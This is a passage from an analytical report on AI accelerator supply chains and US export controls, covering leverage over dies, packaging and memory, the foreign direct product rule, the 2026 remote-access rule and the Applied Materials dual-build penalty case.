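| Packaging grows and Arizona withholds 2,000 dies | 4,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
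| South Korea withholds 82% of HBM | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| All packaging stops | 5,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |

If Arizona withholds 2,000 dies, output stays at 4,000 chips because the packaging plants had no time to process those dies anyway. If it withholds 3,000, the fab becomes the step that limits output, and every two dies withheld beyond 2,000 reduce output by one chip. The fab also becomes the limit if packaging expands to 5,500 slots. The lines then have room for every die, and withholding 2,000 cuts output from 5,000 chips to 4,000. The United States would therefore gain power to withhold AI chips if Taiwan built more packaging plants, even if nothing changed in Phoenix.

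A rough calculation suggests that the real fab is far from that position. On the earlier estimates, Apple leaves about 18,000 of Phoenix's 30,000 wafers a month to other customers. If all of these carried Blackwell dies, with 44 good ones each, the fab would supply about 790,000 dies a month, enough for almost 400,000 accelerators. Packaging them would take about 25,000 interposer wafers a month, or 19% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Withholding that many dies could well hurt Nvidia.

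But this is close to the most the fab could contribute unless its yields are much better, because AMD uses some of the remaining wafers and Nvidia is moving to processors that Phoenix cannot yet make. Bloomberg Intelligence put America's share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity at only about 3.5% for the end of 2025, according to The Economist's *Why Trump’s MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan*.

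Withholding Phoenix's wafers would have more effect if they were of a kind in short supply. If 3-nanometre wafers are still as scarce when the fab starts making them in late 2027 as they were in September 2026, TSMC could replace the withheld wafers from Taiwan only by taking them from another customer.

### What each government could stop

Withholding dies is also a blunt tool for the United States, because a die that leaves Phoenix does not yet have a final buyer. Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell and would decide which customers went short, and many of its largest customers are American. To refuse chips to one particular country, Washington would need a say over finished accelerators, which the fab doesn't provide.

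Taiwan could stop far more. Akimitsu puts its share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92%, so an export ban could hold back most of the world's advanced dies and nearly all the packaging. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act gives the government a legal basis for this by letting it require licences for exports of "strategic high-tech commodities". In June 2025 the government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of buyers for whom exporters need permission. A packaged accelerator may therefore need Taiwan's approval to leave the island, whatever US law requires. Taiwan also has physical custody of Nvidia's chips when they first become usable.

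South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, and its power to withhold memory is nearly as great as Taiwan's power to withhold packaging. In the example, losing the South Korean share of HBM reduces output by almost three quarters. South Korea could also do harm by making HBM more expensive. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. A much higher price for gallium therefore hardly affects the cost of a chip, and only a loss of supply is dangerous. But if HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, as Grunewald and Akula estimate, doubling its price would raise that cost by about 50%.

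South Korea also has good information about its memory exports. 권 reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, based on export statistics for the regions where each company works. The same data show that 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. US trade statistics cannot be used to track Blackwell dies in this way. Bernstein's figures are estimates, and the destination of a memory stack does not show who will buy the finished accelerator.

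Judging by the market data, Taiwan has the power to withhold supply. If China cut the island off with a blockade, China would hold that power instead. Chips are light and travel by air, so closing the ports alone might not stop them at first. But Taiwan imports almost all of its energy, and its plants could not run for long without fuel.

The consequences for Arizona depend on how much packaging exists outside Taiwan. Suppose, in the invented example, that Taiwan makes 8,000 of the 10,000 dies and has 90% of the packaging slots. A complete blockade would leave 2,000 Phoenix dies, enough for 1,000 chips, but only 400 packaging slots. Output would fall from 4,000 chips a month to 400, and 1,200 Phoenix dies would go into storage every month. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining packagers can handle Nvidia's design and that Phoenix still gets the spare parts and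 engineering help it needs.

With 1,500 slots outside Taiwan, output would be 1,000 chips, limited by the Arizona fab. Withholding the fab's dies would then give real leverage, because nearly every new accelerator in the world would need them. This is some way off for the actual fab, since 愛傳媒 notes that TSMC aims to have CoWoS in Arizona only by 2029.

### Stockpiles and Intel's packaging

Stockpiles weaken America's power to withhold dies much more than Taiwan's power to withhold packaging. A company with enough chips in storage could keep going through an interruption, and stocks build up most easily where production exceeds what the next step can use. In the example, the fabs make 2,000 more dies each month than the packaging lines need, so after six months TSMC would have 12,000 spare dies. If Arizona then withheld 3,000 a month, TSMC would be short of only 1,000 a month and could cover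 the gap for a year. There would be no comparable surplus of finished chips, because customers take every accelerator as soon as it leaves the line.

Stockpiling finished accelerators would also be expensive. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million accelerators for 2027, so three months' supply would be 6.5 million. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, that reserve would cost $130 billion, and it would lose value with every new generation of hardware. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working during an interruption, and their owners could go on training and running AI systems. Withholding packaging or memory would therefore slow the growth of computing power, and would take effect only gradually.

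Intel offers the most plausible American substitute. Its process, EMIB, joins dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a large interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Intel gains ground in AI packaging as CoWoS capacity remains stretched* suggests that chips from Phoenix might soon go straight to Intel's plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. In the same article, TrendForce warns that companies now evaluating EMIB, such as Apple and Qualcomm, may not ship Intel-packaged products in the near term. AsiaAI.FYI describes a newer version, EMIB-T, as an option particularly for custom chips from Google and Amazon.

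Intel's packaging would help little in the first months of an interruption in packaging from Taiwan, unless Nvidia had already qualified a version of Blackwell for EMIB. Engineers design a processor and its package together, so moving a chip from CoWoS to EMIB means redesigning the package and testing it again. New lines would also need equipment, which Chen reports takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Intel's packaging is still a good reason to expect that Taiwan's power to withhold packaging will shrink over several years.

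### The cost of refusing and the will to do it

A government that stops its companies from serving a foreign customer also reduces their income. Nvidia has secured roughly 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, according to Domino Theory's *Advanced packaging is the latest AI bottleneck*. If Taiwan refused to package Nvidia's chips, most of those lines would sit idle until other customers filled them. Washington could also retaliate outside packaging, because Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and TSMC's customers rely heavily on American software to design the chips it makes.

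By Bernstein's estimates, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix together earned $16.3 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026, so a complete halt would cost them nearly $180 million a day in sales. But they could recover some of this by making other memory. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, was almost five times as high in that quarter as a year earlier, and that ordinary DRAM revenue was growing faster than HBM revenue. The research firm Counterpoint expects supplies to stay tight because most new memory fabs will not open until 2028.

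SK Hynix has already made such a switch for commercial reasons. It moved some capacity to ordinary memory when technical problems delayed its newest HBM in 2026, according to TrendForce's analysis in 권's article. Because of the shortage, South Korea would lose less by withholding HBM than if ordinary memory were plentiful. This isn't evidence that Seoul wants to do so.

Market shares cannot reveal such intentions. Akimitsu accepts that a supplier with a high share may not even have power over prices if competitors can enter easily or the buyer is powerful. A decision to withhold also depends on alliances, domestic politics and what a government expects in return.

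Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a useful test because a government has withheld it. Akimitsu's concentration index for gallium production was already 9,401 in 2020, almost all of it due to China. China began to require export licences for gallium only in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. By 2025 the index was 9,804. The level of concentration in 2020 was enough to recognise the danger, but not to predict when China would act or against whom.

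In a much smaller case, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025, during a dispute over the status of its representative office there, and suspended them within days. Taipei was evidently willing to threaten a country that buys few of its chips. This is weak evidence about whether it would ever refuse to package American wafers, because the United States is its largest source of arms and home to TSMC's most important customers.

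## What US export regulations say about chips packaged abroad

Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI accelerators from being completed, but the United States claims a say in who buys them, wherever the final step takes place. It does so through the EAR, which provide several separate grounds for applying American law to a chip. More of these grounds can apply to an accelerator with a die made in Arizona than to an otherwise identical one with a die made in Taiwan, but under the rules in force in December 2026, both need a licence for the same sales.

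### Which goods are subject to the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines what is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Everything in the United States is subject to them, no matter who produced it, including goods in transit between two other countries. A server in Houston with Taiwanese dies and a wafer in Phoenix are therefore both subject to the EAR, and shipping either abroad is an export.

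The EAR also cover US-origin items anywhere in the world, so an American-made chip remains under US law after its first buyer sells it. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and giving it a new user or use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence, as the original export can.

A foreign-made good may come under the EAR because of its contents. The de minimis rule applies when controlled US-origin parts make up more than 25% of the good's value, or more than 10% if the good is going to an embargoed country such as Iran. For some goods BIS has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled US-origin part is enough.

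Under the foreign direct product rule, even a product with no American parts can be subject to the EAR if it was made with American technology, software or equipment. The rule matters most for chips from Taiwan.

Any one of these grounds is enough. An accelerator with too little American content for the de minimis rule is still subject to the EAR if the foreign direct product rule covers it. Whether a sale of goods subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the type of good, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and most American exports need none. But BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive these goods without permission, and it can impose new requirements on goods that are already abroad.

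BIS states at the start of part 734 that the part describes how far the government has exercised its authority over exports and does not define that authority. The text is therefore good evidence of what BIS requires of companies but not of what a court would uphold, which bears on Teter's argument that the government has claimed too much.

### The foreign direct product rule for AI chips

Part 734 contains about ten foreign direct product rules, on subjects ranging from satellites to trade with Russia. The one for AI chips applies only to controlled types of chip and computer, chiefly those in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain 3A090 chips. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip with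 a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the strictest category, 3A090.a. A Blackwell accelerator performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000.

The chip must also have been made with American know-how, in one of two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Nvidia's design files very probably qualify, regardless of who owns the machines that make the chip. Alternatively, the chip may come from a foreign plant that relies on equipment derived from listed American technology. The equipment has to be essential to production, but BIS expressly includes testing equipment, so on a literal reading one essential American testing machine in a Taiwanese plant is enough.

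The chip's destination also used to matter, but since January 2025 the rule has covered chips bound for anywhere in the world.

The rule was much narrower when BIS introduced it in October 2022 with its first controls on advanced AI chips, and it applied then to chips bound for China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the 3A090 entry and widened the rule. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, last updated in November 2024, covered chips bound for three groups of countries: those that raise national security concerns (D:1), those that raise concerns about missile technology (D:4), and those under arms embargoes, including China (D:5). It made an exception for countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. It also covered chips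 for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was buying.

Under that version, an accelerator that TSMC made in Taiwan for a Japanese company in Japan was outside the rule. The same accelerator with an Arizona die was arguably still under US jurisdiction as a US-origin item. The fab's location made a modest legal difference, because neither sale ordinarily needed a licence. With jurisdiction over the Arizona accelerator, BIS could have blocked its sale to a particular Japanese buyer by adding that buyer to the Entity List.

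The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to export control classification 3A090 in December 2024. The following month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system and extended the foreign direct product rule to every destination. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply, until mid-May 2025, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced that same May that it would not enforce the rule.

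The worldwide scope remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had disowned the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced it. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

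Companies could easily have missed the change of scope. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign to warn customers that a product may be subject to the EAR. In the April 2026 text of Part 734, the certificate still used the old scope for AI chips, with its three groups of countries, although the rule itself already read "worldwide".

### Which sales need a licence

The United States now claims jurisdiction over essentially every Blackwell accelerator in the world, but it requires licences for only some sales. Most of these requirements are in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. As amended in November 2026, they apply to exports of advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but still exempt closer partners. Exports to Bahrain, for example, require a licence.

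The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Buyers in these countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States and the seller reports the transaction.

A licence is also required for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going to Japan or Germany. This requirement has covered Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries since 17 November 2023, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies began to ask whether the requirement had lapsed too, and BIS issued the guidance to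 say that it had not.

Taiwan is in group A:6 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. It isn't in D:1, D:4 or D:5, or among the five countries added in November. An American company can therefore send advanced AI chips to a Taiwanese company in Taiwan without a licence, unless it knows of a prohibited use or buyer.

Washington could end that freedom. Singapore is in the same group as Taiwan, but since November most sales there have needed a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can extend this requirement to other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Extending it to Taiwan would disrupt Nvidia's own production unless BIS exempted the packaging work. An existing exemption, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), would help, because it lets companies ship controlled chips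 to private manufacturers in many countries for development, production or storage. The November rule kept it, so TSMC could probably still send a wafer to an eligible packaging plant in Malaysia without applying for a licence.

Wafers are also hard to classify, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines 3A090 by performance and a bare die cannot compute. Several provisions suggest that BIS still looks at a wafer's circuits. Under 3A001, the control list's older entry for integrated circuits, exporters must assess a wafer by its circuits once their function is fixed, whether or not the wafer is finished. BIS also confirms that one of its Entity List rules covers both finished and unfinished wafers. Under a separate due diligence rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a when a fab or packaging company exports them.

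Each die provides half of a Blackwell accelerator's processing power, so it would score about 18,000 on its own, well above the threshold. An exporter could argue that a die without memory or a package has no performance to measure. That would matter for a wafer going to China, but a wafer going to Taiwan needs no licence either way.

### Two identical accelerators

Suppose TSMC packages two Blackwell accelerators on the same line in Taiwan, with the same South Korean memory. The only difference is that one uses dies made in Phoenix and the other uses dies made in Taiwan.

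Flying the Phoenix wafer out of the United States is an export under US law. The export needs no licence, but a US exporter must ordinarily file an electronic declaration for a shipment worth more than $2,500, and customs officers can stop the shipment at the airport. The Taiwanese wafer only moves between two plants in Taiwan. It is also subject to the EAR, through the foreign direct product rule, but US officials have no opportunity to inspect it and nobody has to report the move to the US government.

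The memory for both accelerators comes from South Korea. HBM is listed in 3A090, and South Korean plants use American equipment, so these stacks are very likely subject to the EAR too. Shipping them to Taiwan also requires no licence.

Packaging changes the status of the Phoenix dies, because they become parts of a product that TSMC finishes in Taiwan. The finished accelerator may count as a US-origin item, since BIS reads that term broadly, or as a foreign-made good with American content. The foreign direct product rule covers it in either case. Nvidia's designs connect the accelerator to American technology, and TSMC's packaging and testing machines probably do too.

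The machines in Phoenix do not count for the second connection, because the rule refers to plants outside the United States. The packaging plant in Taiwan counts if BIS considers packaging a form of production. BIS takes that view in a note to another of its foreign direct product rules, where producing an integrated circuit includes assembly, testing and packaging. The other accelerator meets the same conditions and has a Taiwanese fab as an additional connection.

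Nvidia can then sell both accelerators worldwide. The table shows what the December 2026 rules require for some typical transactions, assuming that the buyers are neither on the Entity List nor building data centres for Chinese customers.

| Transaction | Arizona dies | Taiwanese dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer goes to the packaging plant in Taiwan | No licence, but a US export | No licence and no export |
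| TSMC packages the dies | No licence | No licence |
| Sale to a Japanese company in Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Sale to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Sale to an American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence, but a report | No licence, but a report |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Licence | Licence |
| Shipment to a Taiwanese manufacturer's server plant in Mexico | No licence | No licence |
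| Sale of the finished server from Mexico to a company in Bahrain | Licence | Licence |

The accelerator is still controlled after it is assembled into a server. The foreign direct product rule expressly covers a chip that the seller knows will go into a computer bound for another country. The server also has its own entry, 4A090, and is probably a direct product of Nvidia's designs for boards and racks. If the server goes to Texas instead of Bahrain, both accelerators end up in the United States, and any later export of either comes under US jurisdiction simply because it starts there.

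In this comparison, the fab's location matters only for the first transaction, and even there it doesn't change the licence requirement. The Phoenix fab gives the United States two forms of physical custody, a record of the wafer's departure and an opportunity to stop it, but no additional right to choose the accelerator's buyer.

The location of the finished accelerator can matter more than the location of the fab. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for some sales to China and Macau case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that the change applies to exports from the United States and requires third-party testing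 there.

Nvidia's H200 can qualify for the easier policy, but Blackwell is too powerful. An H200 packaged in Taiwan would have to be shipped to the United States before Nvidia could sell it to China under that policy. This would give American officials and testers access to the finished chip, whether its silicon came from Phoenix or Taiwan.

### How much an Arizona die counts for

A die made in Arizona would matter more if a court struck down the foreign direct product rule or Congress narrowed it. The United States would then have to base its jurisdiction on the accelerator's American origin or its American content. The de minimis calculation gives an idea of how strong a basis the content would be.

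Under Part 734, companies calculate the fair market value of the controlled US-origin parts as a percentage of the fair market value of the foreign-made product. A part is "controlled" for this calculation only if it would itself need a licence to go to the product's destination. A die's full value can therefore count when the product is sold to China but be excluded when the same product is sold to Japan.

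Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and its two Arizona dies are together worth $2,000. Another company puts eight of these accelerators into a server and sells it for $400,000. All prices in the table are invented. The example assumes that neither product has any other controlled American parts and that both are going to China, where the 25% level applies.

| Invented case | Controlled US content | Product value | US share | Subject to the EAR by content? |
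|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator with Taiwanese dies | $0 | $30,000 | 0% | No |
| Accelerator with Arizona dies worth $2,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 | 6.7% | No |
| Accelerator with Arizona dies worth $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 | 26.7% | Yes |
| Server, counting dies worth $2,000 per accelerator | $16,000 | $400,000 | 4% | No |
| Server, counting dies worth $8,000 per accelerator | $64,000 | $400,000 | 16% | No |
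| Server, if each accelerator is a US-origin item | $240,000 | $400,000 | 60% | Yes |

With dies worth $2,000, the accelerator is far below the limit. It would also fall below the 10% level that applies to Iran, although other rules restrict trade with that country. The result is different if the dies are worth $8,000, and which figure is more realistic is hard to say. Nvidia does not normally sell loose Blackwell dies, so they have no obvious market price. Valuing them at what TSMC charges to make them would give a low figure, while including Nvidia's profit on the design would give a much higher one. When there is no suitable market price, Part 734 allows companies to use another reliable method and makes them responsible for the calculation.

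Further work abroad reduces the American share of a product's value. Dies worth $8,000 put the accelerator above the 25% level, but a server containing eight such accelerators falls below it because its price also includes processors, network cards, cooling and assembly. Moving server assembly overseas could therefore weaken jurisdiction based on content, even though the server contains the same American silicon.

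The de minimis calculation leaves out Nvidia's design work, because Part 734 does not count technology used to design or produce a foreign-made good as part of the good's American content. The design work is probably the American contribution that adds most to the accelerator's price, and it may be enough by itself to satisfy the foreign direct product rule.

Without the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction would depend heavily on whether the accelerator as a whole was a US-origin item. If it was, the United States would keep jurisdiction over the Arizona accelerator wherever it went, and 60% of the example server would be controlled American content. If only the dies were American, both the accelerator and the server could fall outside US jurisdiction. The Taiwanese accelerator would fall outside it in either case. The Phoenix fab therefore provides some insurance against a successful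 legal challenge to the rule, but only for the small proportion of accelerators that contain its dies.

Washington would also have some control over the accelerators' users through software. US-origin software remains subject to the EAR when a company supplies it separately from foreign-made hardware. Software keys that let a customer use controlled hardware need the same authorisation as the hardware itself. If BIS imposes a new licence requirement on a customer, for example by adding it to the Entity List, that requirement also applies to later keys for the customer. Accelerators that need no key would keep working.

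### Control over what a data centre does with its chips

Companies needed a licence to ship Blackwell accelerators to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent them remotely from a data centre in another country, and this did not legally count as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

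The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom but does not declare remote computing itself an export. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

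"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At about 36,000 per accelerator, that is about 333 Blackwells, or fewer than five of the 72-accelerator racks in Nvidia's film. The limit covers data centres linked so closely that they work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

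Suppose a Japanese company buys 720 Blackwells for a data centre in Osaka and uses them all for Japanese customers. It needs no licence. Six months later, it decides to let subsidiaries of Chinese companies use 400 of them, which together have 14.4 million TPP. It now needs permission, even though the chips have not moved or changed hands. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator is responsible for applying even if it took no part in the original export.

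In this case, US jurisdiction depends on the company's customers rather than on where the dies were made. The de minimis exclusion does not apply, so an American component remains under US control even when it is a tiny part of a foreign-made server. The foreign direct product rule covers accelerators with Taiwanese dies.

Data centres that already exceeded the limit when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator that carries on without one may "face future export restrictions". Washington can't easily remove accelerators that are already installed in a foreign data centre, so its strongest means of pressure is the threat to block the operator's next order. This threat works best on companies that want to expand with American chips, and much less well on those that already have all the chips they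 need.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to align remote access with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's accompanying claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects are contestable. That dispute is about what companies were allowed to do before November, and it casts little doubt on the requirement for future sales.

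### Technology, compliance and foreign governments

The foreign direct product rule is powerful because it is very hard to make an advanced AI chip without American technology. This is unlikely to change soon for Nvidia's products, because even if TSMC replaced every American machine in its Taiwanese plants, the chips would still be direct products of Nvidia's designs.

The rule would be much weaker against a foreign company that designed its own processor with foreign software and had it made on foreign equipment. China has been trying to build such a supply chain, and each extension of US jurisdiction gives companies elsewhere another reason to avoid American suppliers. A wafer in Arizona would still be subject to the EAR even if no American technology went into it, but a company that had eliminated American technology would be unlikely to manufacture there.

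The rules also depend on companies investigating their own customers. A seller must find out who owns the buyer, whether the chips will go into another product and, since November, who will use the data centre. BIS's model certificate can help a company pass information to the next firm in the chain, but signing one is voluntary. It is easier for TSMC to know that Nvidia ordered a batch of accelerators than to know who will rent them two years later.

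The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries shows that companies may not consistently follow an existing rule. Quartz (2026) reported that when questions arose about whether such subsidiaries had bought Blackwells without licences, BIS answered that the requirement dated from 2023. If BIS is right, it already had jurisdiction over these sales, and any unlicensed purchases were failures of compliance and enforcement that a fab in Phoenix would not have prevented.

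BIS can punish companies by denying them access to American goods. That is a serious threat to TSMC, which could not run its fabs for long without American machines and spare parts. The threat is much weaker against a one-person trading company that expects to close after a single shipment.

Foreign governments can make the rules easier or harder to enforce. American officials need a host government's consent to inspect a packaging plant or a data centre, and under Part 734, following the EAR does not release a company from its obligations under foreign law. A Taiwanese packager could therefore face conflicting orders if Taipei and Washington disagreed about a customer. In the November rule, BIS threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion, probably because it cannot easily enforce the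 rule abroad by itself.

BIS has also been willing to give up part of its jurisdiction when the government with physical custody of the goods controls their export itself. For certain chipmaking equipment bound for the most advanced production, BIS has set the de minimis level at zero, but it makes an exception if the country that first exports the equipment also controls it. Japan added the relevant machines to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. BIS has made no similar exception for AI accelerators packaged in Taiwan, even though Taiwan has its own licensing system for strategic high-tech goods.

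## The Applied Materials case and goods begun in the US but finished abroad

Whether Arizona dies make a whole accelerator a US-origin item depends on what "US-origin" means. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not define the term in its list of items subject to the EAR, but it explained its reading in some detail in February 2026, when it settled a case about chipmaking machines.

### Machines begun in Massachusetts and finished in South Korea

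Applied Materials, a Californian company, is a leading maker of chipmaking equipment. Its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, builds ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. Between 2016 and 2020 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought 180 of the company's machines for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials' trade compliance staff began preparing for tighter rules in spring 2020. They developed a "dual-build" process, in which the company would start building a machine in Gloucester and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish it, test it and send it to China. On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to sell SMIC this type of equipment. The next day a manager told employees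 to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which meant that supplying it with anything subject to the EAR required a licence.

Applied Materials applied for licences but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while it waited. Its implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112 million to $150 million a year. In March 2021, with applications still pending, it made its first dual-build shipment.

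Each machine consisted of several modules. Applied Materials partly built them in Gloucester and sent them to South Korea with the power supplies, controllers and software needed to complete them. Some of these parts were foreign, but they came from the company's stock in Massachusetts. Workers in South Korea assembled and tested the modules, except for one type that stayed in storage until shipment. An outer enclosure and an automation unit went separately from Singapore to SMIC's plants. All other customers continued to receive their implanters from Gloucester.

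BIS counted 54 completed shipments and two attempted ones between November 2020 and July 2022, worth $126,250,150 in total. In the settlement of 11 February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay twice that amount, $252,500,300. This was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the agency's history, according to a BIS press release (2026). The highest was the $300 million that Seagate paid (Supply Chain Dive). Applied Materials must also complete two audits of its compliance with export controls, and BIS can ban it from exporting for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits.

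### When an unfinished product stays American

Applied Materials had concluded that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Customs officials use this test to decide where an import comes from by asking whether processing has given an article a new name, character or use. The company's staff turned it into a checklist that weighted hours of labour heavily. When a machine passed, they overrode the automatic block on shipments to SMIC. A foreign-made machine could still have been subject to the EAR under the de minimis or foreign direct product rules, but the staff believed neither applied.

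BIS answered that the term "substantial transformation" does not appear in the EAR and that labour costs do not affect an item's origin. Under BIS's test, a product begun in the United States remains US-origin if assembly and testing abroad involve "little or no foreign-origin parts" that reached the foreign plant from outside the United States.

The condition depends on both where a part was made and where it was shipped from. A German power supply would have counted as foreign content if it was sent to South Korea straight from Germany, but not if it was sent from the stockroom in Gloucester. The company's lawyers told BIS that some power supplies, cables and minor parts may have gone directly to South Korea. BIS evidently considered this too little to matter. The enclosure and automation unit from Singapore did not help the company either, because the rest of the machine left South Korea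 without them and SMIC's plants received them separately.

The role of motive is less clear. BIS describes at length the company's fear of losing SMIC, and stresses that the parts left Massachusetts for the "sole purpose" of making equipment for SMIC. But its general statement of the test does not mention purpose, and BIS accepts that the company misunderstood the rules. The most natural reading is that a known, prohibited customer made this an easy case, and that BIS would also have claimed jurisdiction over a machine built the same way for general stock. Lawyers are less sure. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) asks how much motive should matter. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* asks whether the result would change if the parts had not left the United States for one specific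 product. ArentFox Schiff also complains that BIS never says how much foreign content makes a product foreign.

### An Arizona die in a Taiwanese package

A Blackwell accelerator with dies from Phoenix resembles the implanters in that production begins in the United States and a foreign plant does the assembly and testing. But the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory comes straight from South Korea, and the interposer that connects the memory to the dies is Taiwanese.

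These parts account for much of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the two dies at $900. Failed packages add about $1,000. According to Epoch AI's account of its method, the die estimate assumes that a processed wafer costs $17,000 and that 40% to 70% of its dies work. Memory and packaging would still account for much of the cost if those assumptions were somewhat off. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of spending on components in late 2025, and processor dies 13%.

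The accelerator's Korean memory costs three times as much as its American silicon. That is hard to describe as "little or no" foreign content, so the accelerator fails the condition that kept the implanters American. BIS described one situation in which a product stays American and did not say that every other product becomes foreign, so this does not prove that the accelerator is foreign-made. But ArentFox Schiff infers from the order that BIS cares about a product's content and not about the process that made it. If that is right, there is a strong case that the accelerator is foreign-made.

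The dies inside the accelerator would still be American. BIS explains, in a passage it calls "purely informative", that a US part is incorporated into a foreign product if the product needs the part to function, is normally sold with it and is reexported with it. An Arizona die meets all three conditions. US jurisdiction over the accelerator then depends on the value of its American parts or the American technology used to make it.

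The value of the Arizona dies is unlikely to be enough to give the US jurisdiction over the accelerator unless it includes much of Nvidia's profit on the design. In a $30,000 accelerator, the dies would have to be worth more than $7,500, over eight times what Epoch AI estimates they cost to make. In practice, US jurisdiction would rest on the foreign direct product rule, just as it does for an accelerator with Taiwanese dies. The Phoenix fab therefore offers less protection against the loss of that rule than it would if Arizona dies made the whole accelerator American.

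A different design or shipping route could change the result. The table applies BIS's test to five packages, each with at least one Arizona die and all finished in Taiwan. BIS has not ruled on any of them.

| Contents of the package | Foreign parts from outside the US | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona dies and HBM sent from South Korea | HBM, interposer, substrate | Probably foreign-made |
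| Arizona dies and Korean HBM sent from a US warehouse | Interposer, substrate | Uncertain |
| Arizona dies and HBM made in the US | Interposer, substrate | Probably US-origin |
| One Arizona die, no HBM | Substrate | Probably US-origin |
| Arizona die and Taiwanese die, no HBM | Second die, substrate | Uncertain |

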